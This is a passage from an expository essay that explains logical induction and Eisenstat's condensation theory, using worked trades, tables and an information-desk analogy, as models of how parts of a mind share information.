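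The customers are *traders*, which are strategies that place an order every day, such as "buy three shares of this sentence and sell two of that one". The order can depend on all the prices up to that day. Traders have limited computing power too, so a trader must produce its order for day *n* in less time than some polynomial in *n*. If that polynomial is *n*³, the trader has a thousand steps on day 10 and a million on day 100.

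A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day risks at most $10. From day 20 on, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents on every share and can keep buying without limit.

A sequence of market prices is a *logical inductor* if it meets the *logical induction criterion*, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. This criterion is weaker than the usual betting argument for coherence, under which anyone who loses money to a bookmaker even once counts as incoherent. Mara can occasionally lose 80 cents over a number like 51 and still meet the new criterion. She violates it only if the bookmaker has an efficient method for finding such numbers and can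 use it on her forever.

### One trade

Suppose a slow program will eventually print one whole number. Let A be the sentence "the number is even" and B the sentence "the number ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8". We can tell that A and B are equivalent without running the program. But today the market prices A at 0.90 and B at 0.40.

A trader that recognizes the connection sells a share of A for 90 cents and buys a share of B for 40 cents, which leaves it with 50 cents.

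| Number printed | Cash in hand | Pays out on A | Collects on B | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Odd | $0.50 | $0 | $0 | $0.50 |

The trader profits from the relation between the two sentences whether or not the number is even. The market loses 50 cents because its prices didn't reflect that relation.

The trade carries some risk at first because of how the criterion measures a trader's wealth. Each day, the criterion values the trader's holdings under every way of making the sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Until the deductive process has listed enough to show that A and B are equivalent, one of these ways makes A true and B false, which would leave the trader 50 cents down. So a trader that can afford to lose a dollar can hold only two of these trades at a time,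 and if the process takes a year to list the equivalence, the trader's money is tied up for a year.

Traders can even profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, one can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but can't prove either one separately. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents, for $5 in all. When the deductive process lists "one or the other is true", the twenty shares together are worth at least $10.

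The same kind of trade connects a sentence to its negation. In an example from *Market Logic I*, a share of S costs 50 cents and a share of "not S" costs 45 cents. A trader buys a fifth of a share of each, for 10 cents and 9 cents, and hands them to the market maker for 20 cents, since exactly one of the two sentences is true. The profit disappears when the two prices add to a dollar, as the laws of probability require. The rule that lets traders hand in the pair comes from an early draft of the theory. The published version gets the same result by letting traders bet on compound sentences. *Market Logic I* points out that in both versions, prices come to resemble classical probabilities only because the rules of the market assume classical logic.

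### How much money a connection needs

One trader that knows A and B are equivalent may have little effect on their prices. Suppose a simplified market has only two traders, and the first ignores the equivalence. When A's price is p, this trader buys 0.90 − p shares of A, where a negative number means it sells. It trades B the same way, with 0.40 in place of 0.90. If it were the only trader, the prices would settle at 0.90 for A and 0.40 for B.

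The second trader connects A with B. It sells A and buys B in proportion to the difference between their prices, and the amount also depends on how much money it has. The prices settle where the two traders' orders for each sentence cancel out. For example, if the second trader sells one share of A and buys one share of B per dollar of difference, the price of A is 0.733 and the price of B is 0.567. At those prices, the second trader sells 0.167 of a share of A, which the first trader buys, and buys 0.167 of a share of B, which the first trader sells.

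| Shares the connecting trader exchanges per dollar of difference | Price of A | Price of B | Price of B after a proof of A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.895 | 0.405 | 0.406 |
| 0.1 | 0.858 | 0.442 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.567 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.945 |

For the last column, suppose that the deductive process has just listed A as a theorem, so other traders hold A's price at 1. The process has not listed B or the equivalence of A and B. If no trader connects the two sentences, B's price stays at 0.40. A trader that does connect them moves B's price by less than a cent if it has little money, and most of the way to 1 if it has a lot.

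So a fact changes the price of another sentence only when some trader makes the connection and has enough money to move that price. On any given day there may be no such trader, and then the market is in a state much like Mara's, with a high credence in one sentence and a low credence in another that follows from it.

But the connecting trader gets richer. When it exchanges 0.01 shares per dollar of difference, it gains about a quarter of a cent a day at the first trader's expense. If lack of money has been limiting its orders, it can now place slightly larger ones, and the gap closes a little further. Connections that have been profitable before therefore gain more influence over prices. This provides a general reason why some connections get stronger and others don't, which the experiments on analogies and the theories of fragmented belief lacked. It doesn't show whether anything similar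 happens in people.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The criterion only describes what prices should be like. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices for any deductive process. On day *n*, it goes through four steps:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list that includes every efficient one. To make the list, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit doesn't trade that day.
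2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's order so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any case that the theorems so far leave open.
3. It adds all these orders together, with less weight for traders further down the list and for copies with larger budgets. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
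4. It searches for prices at which the combined order would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out.

The last step looks circular because the orders and the prices depend on each other. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy it. Otherwise it's false and everyone should sell. If a trader followed this rule exactly, the algorithm would have no price to choose.

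Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's order to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The connecting trader in the table met this requirement because it traded in proportion to the price difference. A trader in one of the paper's examples does the same with a sentence and its double negation. At prices of 0.90 and 0.40, it exchanges half a share and gains 25 cents, and at 0.66 and 0.64, it exchanges a fiftieth of a share and gains 0.04 cents.

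The algorithm meets the criterion because the combined order can make only limited gains. It gains at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, so it never gains more than a dollar in total. The copies can't lose more than their budgets, and with the weights above, their losses never add up to more than $2. If one copy made unlimited gains, its share of the combined order would too, and losses of $2 couldn't keep the total under a dollar. So no copy can make unlimited gains, and neither can any efficient trader.

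The same reasoning gives a limit on how often the market can make a given kind of mistake. A copy's gains, multiplied by its weight, can't exceed $3. The tenth trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/2,048, so it can't gain more than $6,144. If it makes one trade each time two equivalent sentences are priced 50 cents apart, this mispricing can happen at most about 12,000 times. For the fortieth trader on the list, the limit is about 13 trillion. The actual numbers may be lower, since many other traders may exploit the same mistake sooner, but the guarantee only loosely limits any one mistake.

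We can describe the prices of any logical inductor, not just this algorithm, as the outcome of a market in which traders make the connections. According to *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, if an inductor's prices meet the criterion, they match those of some market that contains all the efficient traders, even though the inductor may work quite differently inside.

### What the theorems promise

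The convergence theorem states that the price of each sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems end up with a price of 1 and refutable sentences with a price of 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" ends up as the sum of their prices. Equivalent sentences therefore end up at the same price, and the market becomes logically omniscient after infinitely many days. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it is easy to get all the theorems right eventually. A reasoner could give every sentence a credence of 0 and change it to 1 on finding a proof, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, but it wouldn't use what it knows for anything.

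*Provability induction* applies when an efficient program writes out an endless series of sentences, all of them theorems. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* then approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The deductive process can confirm each case by running the program, which takes one day for the first input and ten times longer for each input after that, so the twentieth takes 10¹⁹ days. But the sentence "on input 20, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down. A logical inductor eventually learns to trust such sentences on the day they come up, further and further ahead of the proofs.

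Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's results. Ramanujan produced them without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one before he could check it.

The theorems about relations between sentences come closest to a formal statement of internal sharing. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and take the three sentences that say which it prints on input *n*. Exactly one is true, though no one can tell yet which. The market learns to make their prices on day *n* add up to about 1, so if one price rises, the other two must fall in total. If the program prints 0 whenever a second program fails, the market learns to price "the first program prints 0" at least as high as "the second program fails". If each sentence in one series is equivalent to its partner in another, the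 difference between the partners' prices shrinks towards zero. The general theorem covers every relation expressible as a bound on a weighted sum of truth values, as long as an efficient program can write out the relations one after another.

Prices can satisfy these relations without being right about any particular sentence. If exactly three of seven sentences are true and it's hard to tell which, their prices will add up to about $3, but the true ones needn't have higher prices than the false ones. When there is no useful relation to find, prices reflect frequencies. For example, if no efficient method predicts certain very distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

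Another theorem concerns whether the market keeps what it has learned. If the final prices of a series of sentences follow a pattern that is easy to compute, then for large *n* the market keeps the price of the *n*th sentence close to the *n*th value in the pattern from day *n* onwards.

In Mara's case, an efficient program can write out "6 is not prime", "9 is not prime", "12 is not prime" and so on through the multiples of 3. Provability induction guarantees that, from some day on, the market will price the nth sentence in this series above 0.99 on day n. But "51 is not prime" is only the sixteenth sentence, so if the market takes a thousand days to learn the pattern, the theorem implies nothing about that sentence's price on day 16. The deductive process will soon list "51 is not prime" in any case, and its price will end up at 1, but that doesn't address Mara's mistake.

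The criterion constrains what a reasoner shares in the long run, but not on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on finitely many days. You could set every price to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". If Mara took her whole quiz on day 23, she could give any answers and still be a logical inductor.

### How long the market takes

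Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and the bounds on how long its guarantees take to hold are poor. They say the market learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if it prices the *n*th sentence about right on day *n* once *n* is large enough, but they place no limit on how large *n* has to be.

Much of the computation is in the algorithm's last step, which finds prices by trying one set after another. Even if it considered only prices in whole cents, ten sentences would have about 1.1 × 10²⁰ possible sets of prices. For each set, it would have to check up to 1,024 combinations of true and false sentences. The real search uses finer prices and covers more sentences as the days go by.

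One could define "efficient" more strictly, for example by allowing traders only about *n*² steps on day *n*. The market would then run faster but learn fewer patterns, because it would have fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it is mathematically convenient, and nothing in the theory singles it out as the right limit.

Logical induction also gives an agent no way to choose what to think about. The algorithm puts prices on more and more sentences, whether or not anybody needs them. Watson, with a bomb about to go off, needs the answer to one question, but a logical inductor can't devote today's computing time to that question rather than to its other sentences. Elga and Rayo's model treats attention as a choice but assumes that an insight reaches every row, whereas logical induction explains why an insight spreads further in some directions than in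 others.

### Competing hypotheses and shared conclusions

Logical induction borrows heavily from *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and initially gives simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted them well. In the long run the method predicts about as well as any computable method, but no computer can carry it out, and the theory assumes logical omniscience.

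Each hypothesis computes its predictions separately. If a thousand of them need the thirtieth Fibonacci number, each has to compute it, because none has access to another's results. The method compares hypotheses only by how well they predict and combines only their predictions. A hypothesis can use an idea from another only through a third hypothesis that contains both.

Traders can build on each other's conclusions. Suppose one trader is good at working out whether slow programs print even numbers, and a second knows only that even numbers end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The first pushes the price of A up to 0.95. The second sees that B is still at 0.40 and buys it. B's price rises, although the first trader has never considered B and the second doesn't know what the program does. This is the kind of sharing that interested people at MIRI, because one part of the system uses what another part has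 found to reach a conclusion that neither could have reached alone.

However, the traders share only what they bet on. If the first trader proved a useful lemma along the way but didn't bet on it, the lemma has no effect on any price, and another trader that needs it will have to prove it again. Other traders can also see that the price of A has gone up, but not the reasoning behind the bet that raised it.

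Benson-Tilsen points out that both methods take for granted a shared set of things to bet on or predict. Traders may have nothing in common internally, and we can speak of their beliefs only because their bets reveal them. We can compare those "revealed beliefs" because the market treats the things they bet on as the same. If one trader buys the 4,000th sentence and another sells it, they disagree, however their programs process the sentence. Solomonoff's hypotheses likewise all predict one sequence of observations. Benson-Tilsen thinks this condition is easiest to see in a *universal* inductor, whose traders bet on strings of bits that have no fixed meaning and share only positions in a sequence.

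A market can therefore spread information only after someone has expressed it as a sentence that traders can bet on. That rules out some of Benson-Tilsen's examples. Someone balancing a lopsided rod gets information about its weight through their fingers, but not as a sentence, so no trader could connect it with a sentence about where the rod will tip. The student who can picture a slanting plane but can't solve the equations is a less clear case. If both the picture and the equations were already available as sentences, a trader could learn which ones go together, as it did with even numbers and last digits. But most of the student's difficulty is in turning the picture into sentences, and the theory applies only after that step.

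### Prices that every trader can read

Anyone can see every price in this market. Traders have limited time, so an order can mention only a limited number of sentences, and a trader may leave out the one that matters. But the way a sentence is stored never makes its price harder to look up, as can happen with a phone book sorted the wrong way for the search or a memory that comes back only with the right cue.

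Each sentence also has a single price on each day. If the price of "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" is 0.95, it is 0.95 whether we ask Jack who lives in 23-H or how he knows Beatrice Ogden. Writing a separate sentence for each question wouldn't help, because the connecting trader removes price differences between equivalent sentences. The market represents Jack's trouble as a mistake about what is true, when he just can't think of the name.

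The same limitation appears when someone reminds Mara of the product. Suppose we represent her during the quiz by a price of 0.9 for "3 × 17 = 51" and 0.1 for "51 is not prime", and say the prices differ because no trader rich enough connects the two sentences. Then somebody says "three seventeens". This doesn't add a theorem, since "3 × 17 = 51" already had a high price, and it doesn't add a trader or give any trader more money. Nothing in the market would change the price of "51 is not prime", but Mara changes her answer at once. To reproduce that, we would need traders that can read the price of "3 × 17 = 51" when somebody mentions seventeen but not when the examiner mentions only 51.

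## Condensation, or storing information by the questions it answers

Every price in a logical inductor's market is equally easy to look up, which isn't true of the facts in Jack's memory. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) is about how to organise stored information so that an agent has to fetch only a little of it for each question. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, explains the theory in his review *Condensation* (2025).

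Claude Shannon's information theory is mostly about making the whole record short. In Demski's example, Alice keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder and saves ink by using the shortest codes for the most common birds. Suppose half the birds are starlings, a quarter are robins and a quarter are finches. She could write two binary digits for every bird, but if she writes 0 for a starling, 10 for a robin and 11 for a finch, she needs only 1.5 digits on average. That saves about 500 digits over a thousand visits.

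Now she wants to know which bird came tenth. With two digits per bird, she looks at digits 19 and 20. With the shorter code, she can't tell where the tenth entry starts until she has read the first nine. Stronger compression can mix the entries so thoroughly that she has to unpack the whole diary to read one line. Demski explains the theory's name by this contrast: "Compression creates density. Condensation forms discrete droplets."

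### The information desk

Demski asks us to imagine managing an information desk. You have a list of every question that visitors may ask, and your clerks can answer "I don't know" to anything else. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The notebooks tagged with a question must together be enough to answer it. The *score* is the total amount of text the clerk fetches, and lower is better. It doesn't count how much shelf space the notebooks take up or how much thinking the clerk does.

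Suppose visitors want to know where Ana lives, where Ben lives, or both. The town has 64 streets with 16 houses each. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so specifying a street takes 6 bits, specifying a house on it takes 4, and a full address takes 10. The clerks already know that Ana and Ben live on the same street, but not which one, so the two addresses share 6 bits and together contain 14.

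| How the desk stores the addresses | Fetched for Ana | Fetched for Ben | Fetched for both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A separate notebook for each address | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One compressed file | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Ana's address with both tags, and Ben's house number | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| The street with both tags, and a notebook for each house number | 10 | 10 | 14 |

Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits on average than the information it conveys. The minimum is therefore 10 bits for one address and 14 for both, so the last arrangement is the best possible for every visitor. The third stores the same 14 bits, but a visitor who asks only about Ben also gets Ana's house number.

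If half the visitors ask for both addresses and a quarter ask for each one alone, the four arrangements require an average of 15, 14, 13 and 12 bits. With other proportions the averages change, but none of the first three can require fewer bits than the last. This is why the theory depends little on how often visitors ask each question, at least when the information can be organised this well.

Giving the street its own notebook helps only because we assume that people ask several questions at once. If every visitor asked about just one person, separate notebooks would also take 10 bits each time. In Demski's example, the desk has a notebook on fluid mechanics and another on population dynamics, and both subjects use differential equations. If each notebook explained differential equations, the clerk would have to handle two copies of the explanation whenever a visitor asked about both subjects.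 A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with all the questions from both subjects, avoids this duplication.

One notebook can have every tag, so that the clerk always fetches it. Instructions on how to read the other notebooks belong in this one.

### The version with probabilities

Eisenstat's paper replaces the notebooks with random variables, which take different values with different probabilities. The answers to the listed questions are the *given variables*, which can be direct observations or concepts the agent already has. The contents of the notebooks are *latent variables*, which the agent posits to account for the givens. The *contribution relation* replaces the tags and specifies which latents help determine which givens.

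The givens don't have to fully determine a latent. For example, a coin's bias can be a latent even though no finite series of flips reveals it exactly. Demski takes this to mean that an agent can form new concepts that it couldn't have defined using its old ones.

In place of the length of a notebook, the theory uses *entropy*, the average amount of information in a variable, written H. Let Y_S be the latent that contributes to the set of givens S, and let A be the set of givens someone asks about. Eisenstat defines two scores:

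- The *simple score* of A is the sum of H(Y_S) over every S that has at least one member in common with A.
- The *conditioned score* is the same sum, except that each H(Y_S) becomes the entropy that Y_S still has once you know all the latents whose sets contain S and more.

The second score better reflects which notebooks are on the desk together. If one notebook has all of another's tags and some extra ones, the clerk never fetches the second without the first. The notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore leave out anything in the one on differential equations, because its reader will have both.

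To see how the two scores differ, suppose a bent coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. The givens are the flips. One latent specifies the favoured side and contributes to every flip. Each flip also has its own latent, which records how that flip landed.

| Flips asked about | Simple score | Conditioned score | Least possible |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
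| 1 | 2 | 1.469 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.938 | 1.680 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.690 | 5.687 |

Before you know the favoured side, a flip is as uncertain as that of a fair coin, so it contains 1 bit. Once you know it, a flip adds only 0.469 bits. The simple score misses this saving. (You could get the saving in the simple score too by recording whether each flip landed on the favoured side, instead of recording heads or tails.)

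For a single flip, the conditioned score is still 0.469 bits too high, which is also how uncertain you'd be about the favoured side after seeing one flip. After ten flips you'd be almost sure of it, and the excess is about 0.003 bits. So storing general information separately adds little to the score when people ask enough related questions at once, but someone who asks about one flip has to fetch information about the coin that the flip alone couldn't have revealed.

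Eisenstat calls a condensation *perfect* if its conditioned score is the least possible for every set of questions, and *simply perfect* if the same is true of its simple score. The best arrangement of Ana's and Ben's addresses is simply perfect when the street and the two house numbers are independent and every possibility is equally likely. The coin's condensation is not perfect, though it comes close for large sets of flips.

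Some information has no perfect condensation. Stalnaker's machine, which registers whether each of two numbers is even, gives a small example. Suppose visitors can ask whether the first number is even, whether the second is, and whether their sum is. Each answer contains 1 bit if odd and even numbers are equally likely, but the three answers together contain only 2 bits, because any two determine the third.

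With a separate notebook for each answer, the clerk fetches 1 bit to answer one question and 3 to answer all of them. If you remove the notebook about the sum and tag the other two with that question, the clerk fetches only 2 bits for all three answers, but also 2 for the sum alone. No arrangement minimizes every score, because any two of the answers are independent and so have nothing in common to put in a shared notebook.

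Demski notes that perfect condensation sometimes can't even be approximated, because a quantity called *interaction information* can be negative. In the example, knowing one of the first two answers doesn't help you guess the other until you know the third, and then you can work out one from the other. This matters for our puzzle because people often reach new conclusions by combining two facts, neither of which supports the conclusion alone.

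### The version with strings

The information desk is closer to an algorithmic version of the theory, which deals with particular texts instead of probabilities. Jeremy Gillen's notes *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describe a main program that can look up other strings in a list. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still gets those observations right, then add up the lengths of the remaining strings.

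Gillen's example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string describes what a red square is, two more describe the individual squares, another describes the background, and the main program combines them. Producing a single red pixel requires the main program, the general description and the description of that particular square, which is a lot for one pixel. Producing the whole square requires the same three strings, and their total length is close to the minimum for that task. Both squares use the same general description, so it appears only once in the list.

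This version works poorly for coin flips. Suppose we have a thousand random binary digits, about 70% of them ones. The main string should record the 70%, with another string for each digit. A digit with these odds contains only 0.881 bits of information, so a good compression program could store all thousand in about 881 bits. But a string that records a digit can't be shorter than 1 bit. Storing the digits separately therefore takes 1,000 bits whether or not the main string records the 70%, so recording it saves no space.

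We could store the digits in pairs instead, writing 0 for two ones, 10 for a one and a zero, 110 for a zero and a one, and 111 for two zeros. This averages 1.81 bits per pair, or 905 for the thousand digits. But anyone who wants a single digit has to fetch a whole pair, which means reading 1.81 bits on average instead of 1. Larger groups save more storage, so there is again an incentive to compress everything together, but they require reading even more bits to get a single digit.

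Gillen reports a fix from Eisenstat that may be unfinished and unpublished. The main string assigns probabilities to the other strings, and each string's size in bits depends on its improbability instead of its length. A one then counts as 0.515 bits and a zero as 1.737, which gives the correct average of 0.881. Gillen finds this cleaner in theory but harder to apply to examples, and says it usually isn't needed because most useful concepts are much larger than a bit.

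### When two stores match

The main result in Eisenstat's paper is the *objectivity theorem*. Roughly, if two people each make a nearly perfect condensation of the same givens, their latents nearly correspond. When both condensations are perfect, the correspondence is exact in the following sense. For any set of questions, the combined contents of all the notebooks in one store tagged with at least those questions determine the combined contents of all the notebooks with those tags in the other store, and vice versa.

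The word "combined" is necessary. Suppose a second desk also keeps the street in a shared notebook, but adds the street number to each house number before writing it down, starting again from 1 after 16. If Ana lives at 9 Fifth Street, the first desk's notebook about her contains 9 and the second desk's contains 14. Each desk needs 10 bits for one address and 14 for both. You can't work out Ana's house number from the second desk's 14 alone, but you can if you also have the shared notebook, which gives the street as 5.

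Real condensations are rarely perfect, so the theorem's use depends on how far it extends to imperfect ones. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat defines an *almost perfect* condensation by three conditions:

1. There aren't too many latents.
2. If you know enough of the givens that a latent contributes to, you can nearly work out the latent.
3. Take two groups of latents such that each group, if it contains a latent, also contains every latent that contributes to all the same givens and more. Once you know the latents that belong to both groups, neither group tells you much about the other.

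He calls such a condensation *well separated* if any two latents that contribute to more than one given contribute to clearly different sets of givens. If two almost perfect condensations are both well separated, their latents match one to one, and you can nearly work out each latent from its partner. If only one is well separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, a small set of latents in one still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat discusses these results informally and notes that the definition has varied and doesn't yet have a good reference.

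His example is a bag of biased dice. Each given is the sum of a roll of two of the dice, the main latents are the biases of the dice, and each given also has a latent for whatever the biases don't determine. If there are ten dice and you roll every pair a thousand times, each die contributes to 9,000 sums. To condense these sums well, you would need a latent for each die's bias. But if two of the dice were only ever rolled with each other, you couldn't tell from the sums which of them had which bias.

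Eisenstat considers this example rather artificial and would like better ones. One candidate is a random walk, in which someone takes a thousand steps, each equally likely to go left or right. The givens are the walker's positions. We could store the position at step 500 first, then the positions at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Somebody else might start with step 450. Both arrangements meet the third condition exactly, because once you know the walker's position at some step, the earlier positions don't help you predict the later ones.

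The two sets of latents don't match one to one, because the two people divided the walk at different steps. But a few latents from one set are enough to estimate each latent in the other fairly well. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best one can hope for here. He expects similar difficulties with a picture of a tree, where one latent might describe its rough shape and position and others the details of its branches. The theory works best when the large features are much larger than the small ones, and a branch may be too large relative to the tree.

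These results also bear on sharing within a single mind. If two parts have organised the same information well, what one has stored could in principle be translated for use by the other. Demski hopes for similar translation between people and machine-learning models, and suggests treating a neural network's internal activations as givens and condensing them into concepts people can interpret.

But the theorem covers only what information determines, not how hard it is to work out. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them may take longer than anyone has. So two parts of a mind could have matching concepts that neither can translate in time to be useful. The student who could undo a slant in a picture but not solve the equations might be in this position, if both skills are organised well enough for the theorem to apply.

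### Tags and missing tags

Tags contain much the same information as an access table, but sorted by fact instead of by purpose. Condensation adds a penalty, which gives us a reason to prefer one arrangement to another. By that standard, the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H should be in a notebook tagged with both of Jack's questions, so that he fetches it whether he hears her name or her apartment number, but he behaves as though the notebook had only one of those tags.

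This describes Jack better than a market price can, but it doesn't explain how his memory got that way. The model rules out missing tags, because it requires every question's notebooks to be enough to answer it. The phone company had to pay for its second book, but the model penalizes adding a tag only when the question doesn't need the notebook, since the clerk will then fetch that notebook unnecessarily.

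Whoever writes the tags has to know which facts each question needs, and finding that out is the hard part for a mind with a large memory. Gillen's version needs no written tags, because the main program can search the list by content. But the score still counts only the lengths of the strings the program needs and leaves out the computation used to search for them.

A related problem is that the clerk can't answer questions that aren't on the list. Suppose a visitor asks how many houses apart Ana and Ben live. If that question isn't on the list, no notebook has a tag for it, and the clerk says "I don't know" even though the answer is easy to work out from the two house numbers. The visitor can get around this by asking for both addresses and subtracting. This is much like reminding Mara of "three seventeens". In both cases the information was stored, but someone had to ask for it under a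 heading already in use. Condensation makes the listed questions share what they have in common, but it doesn't help with questions nobody anticipated.

Demski doesn't think condensation is a very good model of cognition, and he finds the tags artificial. He would prefer freer retrieval, perhaps with instructions in the main notebook for deciding which other notebooks to fetch. He is also tempted to drop the rule about asking several questions at once, since a request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as a single, more complicated question.

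Together, these two changes make the theory trivial, because you could write a separate notebook for every possible request, compress each one as far as possible, and have the clerk fetch only that notebook. The notebooks for Ana and Ben would be 10, 10 and 14 bits. They are as easy to fetch as the best arrangement in the table, but they take up 34 bits of storage instead of 14, and nothing in them is shared.

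The waste grows quickly. If the desk has addresses for twenty people on the same street, visitors can ask for 1,048,575 different combinations. Writing a notebook for each combination would take about 48 million bits, while writing one for the street and one for each house number would take only 86 bits.

Demski therefore suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. Penalizing only storage would favor compressing everything into one file, while penalizing only retrieval would favor storing every answer separately. He thinks balancing the two might produce a theory of shared concepts without the artificial tags, but he hasn't worked it out.

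### A clerk who thinks for free

Demski's other main reservation is that condensation ignores how much computation an answer requires. The clerk follows every instruction perfectly, however long it takes. If a notebook contains the definition of the Fibonacci numbers, the clerk can produce fib(30) without a cache, and the millions of extra calls add nothing to the score. So the clerk is logically omniscient about whatever is in the fetched notebooks.

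This is a serious limitation for logical facts. In the version with probabilities, "51 = 3 × 17" is certain and has no entropy. Demski points out that a latent contains only information that could have been different, and that anything fixed counts as background knowledge. The answer to "Is 51 prime?" therefore contains 0 bits, and the desk needs no notebook for it. In the version with strings, a few lines on how to test for primes would answer the same question about every whole number, so a clerk who had those lines would never say that 51 is prime.

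If the clerk's computation takes no effort, there is no reason to store a product. We can still describe Mara's mistake by putting her product in a notebook tagged for multiplication but not for primes, but we can't say what a better arrangement would save. If each division took effort, it could be worth keeping 51 = 3 × 17 in a notebook tagged for both multiplication and primes, even though anyone could work it out again.
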